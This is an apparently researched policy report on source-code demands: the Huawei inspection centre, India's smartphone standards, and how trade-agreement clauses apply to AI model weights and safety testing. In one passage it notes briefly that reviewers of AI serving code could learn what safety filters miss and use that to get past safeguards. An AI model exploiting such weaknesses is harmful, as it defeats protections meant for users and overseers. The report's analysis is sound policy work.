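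By then Britain had already decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British officials judged that they could no longer vouch for equipment built with replacement parts, and in July the government banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment and ordered operators to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. The centre continued to work, but the government has not published an oversight report since 2021, according to Total Telecom. After ten years of inspections by security-cleared staff, paid for by Huawei, Britain knew a lot about the quality of the company's engineering but still could not prove there was no backdoor.

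### India's smartphone standards

India had twice dropped demands for telecoms source code before the smartphone dispute began. In 2011 it gave up a plan to make foreign suppliers hand over code and transfer technology, according to Inside US Trade's *India Scraps Telecom Rules Opposed By U.S., But Some Questions Remain* (2011). Grover (2025) reported in *Govt drops demand for telco gear source code* that the government revived the demand for code in a February 2025 notification and had withdrawn it by July. Suppliers then had to provide only a summary of their own security tests. If a security breach raised suspicion about a product, they also had to submit the full test reports and cooperate with the telecom department's code-testing unit.

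The retreat relieved Ericsson, Nokia and Cisco but disappointed Indian equipment makers, which wanted strict testing. Officials had tried to make laboratory review acceptable by protecting the code. According to Outlook Business' *DoT Extends Deadline for Mandatory Testing of Broadband Gears Until Dec 31* (2025), companies could bring the code on their own storage devices, software tools, not people, would examine it, and the laboratory would not copy it and would delete its test data afterwards.

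On 11 January 2026 Reuters reported that India was considering making 83 security standards for smartphones legally binding. *India proposes forcing smartphone makers to give source code in security overhaul*, by Kalra and Vengattil, drew on confidential documents and four people familiar with the talks. Phone makers would have to carry out a full security assessment, which Indian laboratories could check by reviewing source code. They would also have to notify officials before releasing major updates and keep a year of activity logs on each phone. MAIT, an industry group whose members include Apple and Samsung, had objected in a confidential document that code review was "not possible" because of secrecy and privacy.

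The same day, the IT ministry denied that it had proposed to force companies to share source code with the government and called the talks routine, according to Press Information Bureau's *MeitY is conducting routine stakeholder consultations on safety and security requirements* (2026). PTI's *No mandate from govt on source code sharing says MAIT* (2026) reports that MAIT backed the ministry three days later, saying that an official memorandum of 18 June 2025 had overruled any reading of the standard that required disclosure.

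The text supports much of MAIT's account. *The Hindu*, in *No demand for source code, say phone makers* (2026), quoted both versions. Under the 2023 standard, test laboratories would review source code. The amendment replaced this with an internal test report that left out intellectual property but gave the number of vulnerabilities at each risk level. Reuters seems to have worked from the older version, and apparently MAIT did too, since its confidential objections would make little sense if it had known that the review requirement was gone.

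Critics questioned the ministry's denial. Lakra (2026) argued in *When Device Security Becomes State Control* that it contradicted section 6.17 of the proposed standard, which still called for source code review. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, noted that the standards were still on the government's website and asked for the minutes of the government's meetings with companies, as *The Hindu* reported in *Is the government seeking phones’ source code?* The denial was also narrower than it sounded, because a rule requiring companies to send code to an accredited laboratory does not strictly require them to share it "with the government".

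Indian civil society groups disagreed about how dangerous code review itself was. The digital rights group SFLC told Bhushan (2026) for *India's Digital Shield* that review raises no privacy problem in itself, because source code does not contain users' data. Raman Jit Singh Chima of Access Now was more worried about the advance notice of updates. He argued that a state that tests security fixes before users get them could use the flaws those fixes address for surveillance in the meantime.

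The ministry cancelled a 13 January meeting with the companies, according to Business Recorder's *India’s smartphone security proposal faces backlash over privacy concerns* (2026). In mid-February Lakra still described the standard as a proposal, and smartphones remained exempt from the certification scheme that officials had written it for. India had therefore neither imposed the review nor clearly ruled it out.

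### What carries over to AI models

A viewing room works well against bulk copying, because nobody can memorize millions of lines of code, and a model's weights are even harder to memorize. It does much less to protect ideas. A method for selecting training data or keeping a training run stable may fit in a paragraph, and an engineer who understands it can write it down that evening. Banning notes in the room therefore will not protect a developer whose main secret is how it trains models.

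Inspecting weights also requires a different kind of facility, because an inspector can learn something from reading code but not from reading a trillion numbers. The facility must have enough computing power to run the model and tools to examine it while it runs, as secure facilities for testing AI models do.

Reviewers of AI software could learn about exploitable flaws, as Echelon did. The code that serves a model may contain ordinary security holes, and the code around it shows how its safety filters work and what they miss. Software flaws are easier to fix in a hosted model than in ArcSight, because the developer runs the service and can fix them for every customer at once. A weakness in the model's behaviour is harder to repair, because the developer may have to retrain the model or add a filter. Until then, a reviewer who learned how to get past the safeguards could use the method.

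The greatest difference from conventional software is that an AI model's source code reveals little about how the model behaves. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rule that blocks a payment or opens a port, and an inspector can read that rule. A language model's serving code mostly describes a long series of multiplications, and the weights determine the output. Essentially the same serving code could run both Meta's original Llama models and DeepSeek's retrained versions, so an inspector who read only that code could not tell them apart. Training code reveals more, such as which behaviours the developer rewarded, but even the developer has to test the finished model to find out what it learned.

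Banbury's matching problem is easier to solve for weights than for source code if the model runs inside the host country, and harder if it runs abroad. Weights need no compiler, so when the model runs locally, officials can compute the inspected file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the file in use. If the model runs in a data centre abroad, they see only its replies and must trust the developer's word about which file produced them. They could send the same questions to the inspected model and the public service, but small differences in hardware can change the wording of an answer, and a developer may send some requests to a different model.

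Frequent updates add to the work of inspection. Indian officials found that makers of broadband equipment customised their software so often that a single device model had many different fingerprints, and testing each version would have cost too much. AI developers also change their models, instructions and filters often, sometimes without announcing it. A government that inspects one version would need a rule about which later changes require a new inspection, or its approval would soon apply to a system no longer in use.

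## What do trade agreements say about demands for source code?

A source-code clause in a trade agreement bars governments from requiring source code as a condition of market access. No such clause bound Russia or China when they made the demands that Western software companies resisted. The clause spread through the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States and eleven other Pacific countries signed in 2016. The United States withdrew the next year, and the other eleven kept the clause in a successor agreement, the CPTPP, which took effect at the end of 2018.

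These clauses bind governments, and a company that faces a forbidden demand normally has to persuade its own government to complain. The clauses also protect only companies from countries that belong to the agreement. For example, Japan's promise in the CPTPP doesn't protect an American developer, which has to rely on a separate agreement between the United States and Japan.

### How a clause works

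Most later source code clauses borrow from Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, which protects software owned by a "person of another Party", a term that includes companies. Protection depends on who owns the software, so it doesn't matter whether the servers are in the host country or abroad.

The article protects only the source code of mass-market software, and the agreement does not define "source code". The article covers an app with millions of users but probably not a program written for one bank. It does not protect software used for critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

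The article forbids governments to require "the transfer of, or access to" the code. Filing copies, as China's bank regulator wanted companies to do in 2014, would be a transfer, and access would include the supervised reading that Russia required. The clause treats the two alike, although companies cared a great deal about the difference.

A demand breaks the rule only if the government makes it a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use of the software. A law that denies approval to anyone who withholds code clearly sets such a condition. An official's hint is much harder to prove, and a request that a company can safely refuse may not be a condition. Apple turned down China's request for source code and kept selling iPhones there, so the United States would have had a weak case even if China had agreed to such a rule.

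Some exceptions are in the article itself. Companies may agree in a commercial contract to provide code, and governments may require changes to software so that it complies with the law. Other exceptions are elsewhere in the agreement. The chapter on electronic commerce does not apply to government procurement, so a ministry can ask for the code of software it is buying for its own use. A general exception also lets a government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security, which gives a security agency considerable discretion.

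### How the texts differ

| Agreement | What it protects | What it bars | Main exceptions in the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software, but not software for critical infrastructure | Requiring transfer or access as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Commercial contracts; changes needed to comply with the law; patent matters |
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | Requiring transfer or access as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Specific investigations, inspections, examinations, enforcement actions and court proceedings |
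| US–Japan Digital Trade Agreement, Article 17 | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | Requiring transfer or access as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Nearly identical to the USMCA's |
| EU–Japan, Article 8.73 | Source code | Requiring transfer or access for any purpose | Voluntary transfers; competition and intellectual property cases; security and other general exceptions |
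| EU–UK, Article 207 | Source code | Requiring transfer or access for any purpose | Voluntary transfers; courts; competition authorities; regulators protecting the safety of users online |
| EU–Singapore Digital Trade Agreement | Source code | Requiring transfer or access as a condition of import, export, distribution, sale or use | Voluntary transfers; checks on whether software complies with the law |
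| Ten US Agreements on Reciprocal Trade | Technology, production processes, source code and "other proprietary knowledge" | Requiring transfer or access as a condition of doing business | Specific investigations and proceedings, for source code and algorithms only; some agreements add more |
| RCEP | No clause | – | – |
| DEPA | No general clause; protects design details of encryption in commercial products | Requiring those details as a condition of manufacture, sale, import or use | Government networks; supervision of financial institutions |

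The USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that replaced NAFTA in 2020, goes further than the CPTPP. It drops the limit to mass-market software and the exclusion of critical infrastructure. It also protects algorithms, meaning defined sequences of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result. However, regulators and courts may order a company to preserve source code and make it available for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". They must guard the code against unauthorised disclosure, and under a footnote the company does not lose trade-secret protection by handing it over.

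Much depends on the word "specific". It clearly covers a regulator investigating one product after an accident, but not a rule that every seller must file its code before launch. Many approval systems fall in between, because officials examine each product individually but do so for every product. A government could call each review a specific examination, though a complainant would answer that this reading allows the condition the clause forbids.

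The European Union's agreements with Japan and the United Kingdom forbid any requirement to hand over source code or give access to it, whether or not it is a condition of sale. The ban covers even requirements imposed years after a product reached the market, so the agreements need longer lists of exceptions. *Digital Trade Rulez*, from the trade-policy newsletter Most Favoured Nation, reproduces Article 207 of the EU–UK agreement in full. Under that article, the agreement's general and security exceptions apply to certification procedures, in addition to the exceptions in the table. A government may therefore demand to read code before certifying a product if it can justify the measure under one of those general or security exceptions.

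This article has already influenced the EU's AI Act. Most Favoured Nation, citing Euractiv, describes an internal note of 9 April 2021 in which the European Commission's trade department asked for changes to the draft. The draft would have given outside auditors and national authorities "full" access to the source code of high-risk AI systems. The trade officials wanted the word "full" removed, access limited to checking compliance, and a duty of confidentiality added. All these changes appeared in the draft the Commission published later that month. Nobody had brought or threatened a dispute. A source-code clause can therefore narrow a government's powers while officials are still writing the law, in a process that outsiders rarely see.

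RCEP, a 15-country Asia-Pacific agreement that includes China, has no source-code clause and only lists source code as a topic for future dialogue. DEPA, a digital trade agreement that Singapore, Chile and New Zealand signed in 2020, has no general source-code clause either, but it bars governments from demanding private keys and other secret details of a product's encryption. Countries in these agreements may have promised more in other agreements. Japan, an RCEP member, has accepted source-code clauses in the CPTPP and in its agreements with the United States and the EU.

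### The American reversals

In 2019 the United States proposed a source-code rule in talks on electronic commerce among a large group of WTO members. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for that rule and for others that would protect cross-border data flows and limit requirements to store data locally. The USTR said that many countries, including the United States, were re-examining their approach to data and source code, and that it wanted to leave room for those debates. Congress was then considering new laws on large technology companies, and supporters of the withdrawal feared that a trade rule would help the companies resist them. Business groups and several senators objected that the United States was giving up protection for its exporters and helping China.

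The decision applied only to the WTO talks, and the clauses in the USMCA and the agreement with Japan stayed in force. But the rule lost its strongest supporter. The text negotiators published in July 2024 contains no source-code clause, and the United States did not endorse even that reduced version.

The clause returned in October 2025, when the second Trump administration signed Agreements on Reciprocal Trade (ARTs) with Malaysia and Cambodia. In each deal, the United States offered lower tariffs than it had announced that April, and its partner made many commitments on trade and security. In *Trade Turbulence*, the consultancy BowerGroupAsia expected the first agreements to become models for the rest of Southeast Asia. Indonesia signed in February 2026 with much the same wording on source code. Jordan became the tenth partner on 21 July, according to International Trade Insights' *Reciprocal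 Trade Agreement*.

### What the ten ARTs forbid

CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) is the most convenient comparison of these agreements. CCIA is an American industry association whose members include Amazon and Google. The paper favours the clauses in its commentary but quotes them in full.

The common wording bars the partner from making American people and companies hand over or give access to any technology, production process, source code or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business there. It also bars the partner from making them buy, use or favour a particular technology. Most of this comes from an older kind of rule, found in NAFTA's investment chapter, which barred governments from making foreign investors transfer technology, a production process or other proprietary knowledge to someone in the country. The ARTs combine that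 rule, which was aimed at joint-venture bargains like China's, with the newer one on source code.

The combined rule is wider than either of its parts. NAFTA's rule protected investors, but an agreement on reciprocal trade (ART) protects an American company even if it has no office or factory in the country. "Doing business" also covers more than importing or selling a program, and could include a licence to run a data centre. Only the partner country makes the promise. In Taiwan's agreement, the two sides merely affirm that the United States has no such measures in place against Taiwanese companies. Appleton (2026), in *Reciprocal in Name Only*, counted about 200 uses of "Indonesia shall" in the Indonesian agreement and nine of "United States shall".

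All ten agreements copy the USMCA's exception for specific investigations, but the exception is narrower than their prohibition, which covers technology and proprietary knowledge of every kind. The exception allows regulators to obtain only source code and algorithms expressed in that code. Read literally, the agreements let an investigator order a company to produce its code but not its other technical secrets, at least where the company's right to do business depends on complying. The drafters may not have intended this, and a government could argue that the exception must cover whatever an investigation needs. The difference in scope matters for AI because it is unclear whether model weights are code, an algorithm or some other technology.

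The individual clauses differ in ways that are easy to overlook:

| Partner | Does the clause exclude government procurement? | Wait after both sides give notice | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Yes | 60 days | – |
| Bangladesh | Yes | 60 days | Bars only involuntary transfers; allows terms on source code in commercial contracts |
| Cambodia | No | None | – |
| Ecuador | Yes | 30 days | – |
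| El Salvador | No | 5 days | – |
| Guatemala | No | 30 days | – |
| Indonesia | Yes | 90 days | – |
| Jordan | No | 60 days | – |
| Malaysia | Yes | 60 days | Exceptions for contracts, critical infrastructure, legal compliance and prudential measures |
| Taiwan | No | 1 day | – |

CCIA writes that most of the agreements exclude government procurement, but only five of the ten clauses it quotes do so. Jordan's clause has no such exclusion, so if its health ministry wanted to inspect the code of an American system before buying it, Jordan would have to argue that the terms of one contract are not a condition for doing business in the country. Indonesia could cite its exclusion in the same situation.

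Bangladesh's clause uses the word "involuntarily" but leaves unclear whether a company that signs only to stay in the market has acted voluntarily. This could lead to the same dispute that China and its critics had over joint ventures.

Malaysia obtained the widest exceptions. Article 3.4 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025) lists six. The exceptions for commercial contracts and legal compliance follow the CPTPP, to which Malaysia also belongs, and the exception for specific investigations follows the USMCA. The exception for prudential measures covers the soundness of financial firms and the safety of payment systems, so a central bank could inspect an AI system that approves payments.

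The ART gives Malaysia less freedom over critical infrastructure software than the CPTPP, whose source code clause excludes such software entirely. Under the ART, Malaysia may require access only as far as needed for the infrastructure to function effectively, and it must protect what it sees. Even so, this exception is the most useful of the six for a safety regulator, because it does not require a specific investigation and covers "software", not just source code. Malaysia could use it for routine checks of an AI system that helps run the electricity grid, but not of a general-purpose chatbot that people use at home.

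### Which agreements are in force?

An ART takes effect only after both governments have completed their legal procedures and notified each other in writing. In February 2026 the trade expert Deborah Elms told Fortune (2026) that none of the deals was in force. CCIA's comparison, updated on 18 August, sets out the procedure for each agreement but does not report that any had completed it. A signed ART therefore cannot be counted on as binding law without proof that the two governments have exchanged notices.

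A US Supreme Court ruling removed much of what the partners had bargained for. On 20 February 2026, the day after Indonesia signed, the Court held that the emergency-powers law behind the April 2025 tariffs does not allow a president to impose tariffs. Most American concessions in the ARTs were reductions in those tariffs, according to White & Case's *United States terminates IEEPA-based tariffs following supreme court decision*. The administration replaced them with a temporary 10% tariff under another law. That left many countries, with or without a deal, facing a lower rate than before, as Manak points out in *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals*.

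Malaysia's position has been the most confusing. In March its trade minister, Johari, called the agreement "no longer applicable", but neither government produced written notice of termination, according to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026). Under Article 7.5, either side can end the agreement by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days, so a minister's remark is not enough. In November Malaysia was again relying on the deal. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reported that Johari wanted to hold Washington to the agreed tariff rate because Malaysia had been among the first to sign.

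Argentina's agreement, signed in February, still had no legal force in late August, when the United States pressed the country to ratify it (Silva, 2026, *Washington Presses Argentina to Ratify the US Trade Agreement*). By mid-October the two governments had rewritten it to take account of the court ruling, but Argentina's Congress had not yet approved it (The Rio Times, 2026, *Argentina Trade Deal Gets a US Rewrite*). In early July, Lopez (2026) wrote in *Guatemala's US Trade Deal Hangs on a July Tariff Deadline* that Guatemala's agreement was due to take effect once the temporary American tariffs lapsed late that month, but that forecast doesn't show that it did.

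The deals still have some value to both sides after the ruling. Jordan signed five months later, in return for a 10% tariff, while some other countries might face 12.5%. In November the USTR proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners under Section 301, the law it had used against China in 2018. According to The News International's *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?* (2026), Indonesia said its rate would match the one in its agreement. Cambodia, which had also signed, faced up to 18%, and possibly more if talks went badly. A government that still hopes for a better rate has a reason to avoid new source-code demands even if its agreement never enters into force.

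### How the clauses would be enforced

Under the CPTPP and the USMCA, a government can take a complaint to a panel of independent experts. If it wins and the other side does not comply, it can withdraw trade benefits. The ARTs do not provide for a panel. A government that believes its partner has broken the agreement should seek consultations "when practicable" and may then act under its own law. In practice, the United States would decide for itself whether a partner had broken the source-code clause, and could respond with tariffs.

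This makes enforcement faster but less predictable. If a partner has a reasonable argument that its safety inspection counts as a specific examination, there is no neutral body to hear it. Under Bangladesh's agreement, the penalty is a return to the tariff rate announced in April 2025. Since the Supreme Court has ruled out the legal basis for that rate, the United States would need a different one, such as Section 301.

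Partners that comply can also expect little stability in return. Congress had no role in approving the agreements, and Manak notes that they can be modified constantly and terminated quickly. Every agreement except Cambodia's leaves the United States free to impose further tariffs for reasons including national security, even if the partner has kept its promises.

The USMCA has a firmer legal basis, but its long-term future is uncertain. Its first joint review was due on 1 July 2026. At a review, each of the three governments can confirm that it wants to extend the agreement for another 16 years. If any of them does not, they must hold a review every year, and the agreement expires in 2036 unless all three agree to extend it before then. Article 19.16 would therefore stay in force for years even without an extension, unless a government withdrew, which requires six months' notice, or a renegotiation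 changed the article. Appleton presented the ARTs in June as a preview of what Washington would ask of its neighbours. If the ARTs' wording replaced Article 19.16, Canada and Mexico would have to protect American companies' proprietary knowledge in general, and might lose the matching protection for their own companies.

### Arguments for the clauses, and New Zealand's doubts

Supporters of source-code clauses argue first that the clauses protect trade secrets. Unlike a patented invention, a trade secret loses its legal protection once it becomes generally known, and a court award cannot make it secret again. CCIA argues that the clauses stop regulators from using licences and certificates to extract a company's most valuable knowledge or push the company towards local technology. The clauses also help companies that are afraid to complain, as many were in China, because their home government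 can object on behalf of the whole industry without any one company leading the complaint.

Defenders can add that most governments give up little by agreeing not to demand source code. Most Favoured Nation observes that digital trade rules tend to commit countries to go on doing what they already do, and few governments demand source code today. But this also weakens the defenders' case, because a rule that changes nothing now may bind a future government that has a good reason to inspect a product's code. A regulator may also need to read code to find the problem that would justify a specific investigation.

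New Zealand has the most developed official reasons for caution, which come from its domestic law and history. The Waitangi Tribunal, a standing commission, examines claims that the government has broken the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. Māori claimants brought it a case about the CPTPP's rules on electronic commerce, including the source-code clause. They wanted Māori to have a say over data about their communities and the systems that use it, and feared the trade rules would limit how far the government could protect that interest.

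The Tribunal found that the risk to Māori interests was significant and that relying on the agreement's exceptions to reduce it was not enough. It concluded that the government had failed in its duty of active protection and so had breached the principles of the Treaty. This is a serious criticism of trade negotiators' usual practice of pointing to the exceptions when concerns about source code are raised. An exception helps a government only after another country has challenged its policy, and officials who fear a challenge may never adopt the policy. The Commission's changes to the draft AI Act show that this can happen.

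The finding did not release New Zealand from the CPTPP, but it affected the country's later agreements. New Zealand made no promise on source code in its trade agreement with the United Kingdom, although Australia did in its own agreement with the UK. New Zealand did accept a source code clause in its 2023 agreement with the European Union, but the clause answers part of the objection. Under it, regulators and the bodies that certify products may examine source code before or after a product goes on sale, to check whether it complies with the law, including rules against discrimination and bias. They do not need to open a specific investigation first.

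## Do those trade rules cover model weights and safety evaluations?

The source-code clauses in the CPTPP, the USMCA and the ARTs do not mention model weights, so whether they cover weights depends on how one interprets wording that negotiators mostly chose for conventional software. No trade panel appears to have interpreted such a clause. The Waitangi Tribunal's finding concerned New Zealand's duties to Māori, and it cannot settle what the CPTPP means for other countries. A panel would follow the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which starts from the ordinary meaning of the words in context and in light of the treaty's purpose.

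### Are weights source code, or an algorithm?

The ordinary meaning of "source code" favours leaving weights out. *Algorithms Off-limits?* (Irion, 2022) starts from the dictionary definition, a program in a source language. Nobody writes or reads weights in such a language. TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, protects computer programs "whether in source or object code" (object code is machine code), so negotiators knew how to name both forms, but the source-code clauses name only source code. The USMCA's digital chapter, reproduced in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), also has a much broader term, "digital product", which covers programs, text, images and other digitally encoded products, but the chapter's source-code clause, Article 19.16, does not use it.

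The case for including weights begins with the definition of "source code". Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) report in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, a policy brief from Oxford, that computer scientists have not settled on one and often call machine-learning models "code" because a computer can execute them. On that reading, the clauses might even cover training data. Irion adds that source code can be machine-generated, so it may not matter that no person wrote the weights. The meaning of treaty terms can also widen as technology changes. In 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body held that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings covered music sent over the internet, because the words were general enough for their scope to change over time.

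The clauses are meant to protect trade secrets from governments that control market access, and that purpose also favours including weights. But a panel uses purpose to choose between meanings a term can have, and it is hard to read "source code" as including weights.

Industry requests suggest that USMCA Article 19.16 doesn't clearly cover model weights. In November 2025, CCIA (2025) asked US negotiators for a new annex in which the three governments would promise not to require disclosure of weights as a condition for marketing an AI application. The same list of requests refers to "a model's weights or source code", which seems to treat the two as separate. A lobby group's wording doesn't bind a panel, and negotiators sometimes add a sentence only to remove a doubt. Still, the request would be largely unnecessary if the article already plainly covered weights.

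The USMCA also protects an "algorithm expressed in that source code". Running a model involves the kind of sequence of steps the agreement calls an algorithm, and those steps would produce nothing useful without the weights. But the weights may not count as "expressed" in source code, because the code that runs a model sets out the steps and loads the weights from a separate file, much as a payroll program reads tax rates from a table. A newer agreement between Britain and Ukraine, quoted by Jones and colleagues, is clearer, protecting an algorithm embedded in source code but not the same algorithm in any other form.

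Weights therefore probably fall outside the CPTPP and USMCA clauses, though a company's government could argue the opposite without embarrassment.

### The wider words in the ARTs

The ARTs also protect "a particular technology" and "other proprietary knowledge", and unpublished weights easily fit both descriptions. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued an export rule that listed the weights of the most advanced closed models under "technology" rather than "software". It abandoned the rule that May.

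The ARTs explicitly protect source code, which is also part of a finished product. A host government would therefore have a weak argument if it replied that a weights file is a finished product, whereas "technology" in the older investment rules meant know-how passed to a local partner.

Whether a government that demands model weights benefits from calling them source code depends on the agreement. Under the USMCA, it would do better to argue that weights are not source code, because then the prohibition would not apply. Under an ART, the prohibition applies either way, so the government would do better to argue that weights are source code, because the exception for investigations covers only source code and algorithms. Malaysia, which belongs to the CPTPP and has signed an ART, could need both arguments.

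### Four measures under three clauses

The table shows how the clauses would apply to four hypothetical measures, assuming that the agreement is in force, which is doubtful for the ARTs, and that the developer comes from a partner country. The standard ART clause is taken from the American Institute in Taiwan's *Reciprocal Trade Between the United States of America and Taiwan*, and its only exception is for specific investigations and proceedings. The results do not account for general and security exceptions elsewhere in an agreement.

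| Measure | CPTPP | USMCA | Standard ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer files its evaluation reports before launch | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed for results; doubtful for secret methods |
| Officials test every model through an API before launch | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Doubtful |
| A regulator inspects one model's weights after an incident | Probably allowed | Allowed | Doubtful |
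| A licence requires the developer to deposit its weights | Probably allowed; barred if weights are source code | Probably allowed; barred if weights are source code or a protected algorithm | Barred |

An evaluation report is not source code, so the CPTPP and the USMCA let governments require one, provided it doesn't have to include code. Some agreements give governments a second defence. According to the UK government's *UK-Australia Free Trade Agreement Chapter 14*, the source-code article does not apply to information a government holds, or to measures on collecting it. The CPTPP and the USMCA have similar wording. Read literally, this would also let a government collect source code, which would remove most of the article's protection, so a panel would probably read it more narrowly. Under an ART, a government should be able to require a table of test results, but a report explaining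 how the developer's safeguards work could contain proprietary knowledge.

API testing is more contested. Irion argues that an API is written in source code, so a clause that protects source code also shields the API from government demands. Jones and colleagues think even a fairly narrow reading of such a clause could have this effect. The argument seems to go too far, because a tester who sends a question and receives an answer never sees the API's code, just as a bank's customers never see the code of its website. If using software counted as access to its source code, almost any mandatory test of a program would break the rule. The argument is stronger when a government dictates how the interface must work or asks for its internal specifications.

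The ARTs are riskier for API testing because they forbid requiring "access to" a technology, and a tester who uses a model has access to it in the everyday sense. It would be odd to deny officials what any customer can buy, but that argument doesn't cover unreleased models or versions without safeguards, which officials most want to test.

The USMCA is clearest on inspections after an incident. If its rule covers weights, so does its exception for investigations, because both use the same words. The CPTPP has no such exception. If weights were source code, the result would depend on the penalty for refusing access. A ban on selling the model would probably make access a condition of sale, but a fine would not. The distinction between a fine and a ban may also be a government's best defence under an ART, because the company could argue that its weights are technology but not source code, so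 the ART's exception doesn't apply.

The deposit is the measure closest to the forced technology transfer that the ARTs were written to prevent. The other two agreements would probably let a government demand the weights, which are the working model, but not the serving code, even though losing the code is much less dangerous. When negotiators protected source code in 2016 or 2018, it was the most sensitive part of most software.

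The table also leaves out government purchasing, which the CPTPP and USMCA chapters exempt. Jones and colleagues warn that this exemption may not extend far down a supply chain. If a ministry buys a chatbot from a local company that built it on a foreign model, the ministry has no contract with the foreign developer, and a demand for that developer's code may fall outside the exemption.

### Is routine testing a "specific" examination?

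Tests through an API probably need no exception. White-box testing and code review might need one, in which case a government would have to show under the USMCA and the ARTs that it wanted access for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination", an enforcement action or a court case.

A government that checks every model before launch can point out that inspections and examinations don't require suspicion. Garages, for example, inspect every car, and patent offices examine every application. If the drafters had meant to cover only suspected wrongdoing, "investigation" and "enforcement action" would have been enough. The government can also point out that each model gets its own file, tests and decision.

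This reading leaves the clause little to forbid, since a government could demand code from every seller by opening a numbered file for each. The duty to "preserve and make available" code also sounds like a rule about evidence. Irion reads the exception as limited to case-by-case enforcement after the fact, and Jones and colleagues report the criticism that it doesn't allow checks before launch. The Britain–Ukraine text drops "specific" and adds bodies that certify products. Its negotiators evidently wanted a broader exception, but a later agreement between two other countries cannot change what the United States, Mexico and Canada agreed.

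A panel would probably reject a rule that routinely gave officials the source code of every model. But the exception does not require that the product already be on sale. If API tests before launch showed that a model had an unexplained ability to break into computer networks, a regulator could order a closer look at that model and give its reasons in writing. This would be a specific examination in the ordinary sense, even though the tests that led to it were routine.

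The exception also requires that the code go to a "regulatory body". Some governments have AI institutes that test models by agreement but have no regulatory power, so they might not qualify. Private auditors and academic researchers are even less likely to qualify. Jones and colleagues suggest rewriting the exception to cover assessments "by or on behalf of" a regulator, which would let officials hire outside experts.

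### What applies without a source-code clause?

Most pairs of countries have no source-code clause between them. Nearly all countries belong to the WTO, but its rules contain no general ban on demanding source code or weights. China promised not to tie investment approvals to technology transfer, but that promise was part of the special terms on which it joined.

A model that runs on a developer's servers abroad is most naturally classed as a service. Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), each member lists the sectors it opens to foreign suppliers and any limits it keeps. In those sectors, it may not treat foreign suppliers worse than local suppliers of similar services. A testing rule that applies equally to everyone will usually comply, but one that covers all foreign models and exempts comparable local ones may not. Even a rule worded the same for everyone can break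 the agreement if it gives local suppliers a competitive advantage in practice.

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers goods, such as a phone or robot with a model inside it. It allows governments to test products before sale, but no more strictly than necessary. Officials may ask only for the information they need to assess compliance and set fees, and they must protect the company's legitimate commercial interests. These rules would suit AI testing well, but they probably don't cover a chatbot that customers use over the internet. *Chapitre 14*, the French text of the CPTPP's digital chapter published by New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT), has a footnote that expressly leaves open whether digital products sent electronically are goods or services.

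The ARTs add a separate duty for goods. Article 2.2 of Malaysia's agreement, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, requires Malaysia to admit, without further conformity assessment, American goods that meet applicable American or international standards. If the United States adopted a standard for AI in household robots, Malaysia might have to accept American robots that met it without running its own tests. Taiwan made a similar promise, but only for American standards aligned with international ones.

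Article 39 of TRIPS protects information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. Closed weights easily meet this test. WTO members must let the owner prevent others from obtaining or using the information in ways "contrary to honest commercial practices". The rule is mainly about competitors and spies, and it doesn't stop a regulator from asking for a secret.

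Another paragraph of Article 39 shows that the drafters anticipated such requests. When a government requires secret test data before approving a new medicine or farm chemical, it must protect the data against unfair commercial use, and against disclosure unless public safety requires it or other safeguards are in place. The paragraph lets governments demand the data and regulates what happens to it afterwards. It does not cover AI, but a government could adopt the same approach in its own law.

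#### When can a government rely on an exception?

A government that breaks a GATS rule can still defend itself under the agreement's general exceptions. It must show that the measure is necessary for an accepted aim, such as protecting human life or public order, and that it does not discriminate unjustifiably. The public-order exception requires a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would probably meet that standard, while one that sometimes gives poor financial advice would not.

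Proving that a measure is "necessary" is usually the hard part, because the other side can propose a less restrictive one that would work as well. A government that demanded a deposit of weights would have to explain why testing on the developer's premises was not enough. A measure can also fail because of unequal treatment. In a 2005 online gambling case, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that American bans were necessary to protect public morals, but the United States had not shown that it applied them equally to domestic companies taking remote bets on horse races. Irion adds that the burden of proof falls on the government using the exception, and that the lack of agreed international standards for AI makes the outcome harder to predict.

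Security exceptions differ between trade agreements. The GATS lets a member take action it considers necessary for its essential security, but only in listed circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel interpreting a similar exception in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine held that the panel could judge for itself whether such an emergency existed. The CPTPP and the USMCA have no such list, so a security agency can more easily justify an inspection under them. Malaysia's ART gives governments less room to do so. In Article 7.1 the two sides "recognize" their WTO rights to protect security and pursue public policy, but that does not by itself create an exception to the ART.

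### Do the clauses hinder AI regulation?

Irion objects that the clauses make ordinary regulation, such as laws requiring independent audits, certification or standard interfaces, a violation unless an exception applies. A 2021 primer for trade negotiators by Dorobantu, Ostmann and Hitrova, which she quotes, is more balanced. It says the clauses reassure foreign developers but limit a government's power to examine code, even when the exemptions are extensive. Dorobantu and Irion later wrote the Oxford brief with Jones, which recommends that Britain stop negotiating such clauses and rely on trade-secret law. The brief notes that companies can enforce trade secrets themselves in national courts, while only a government can invoke a source-code clause.

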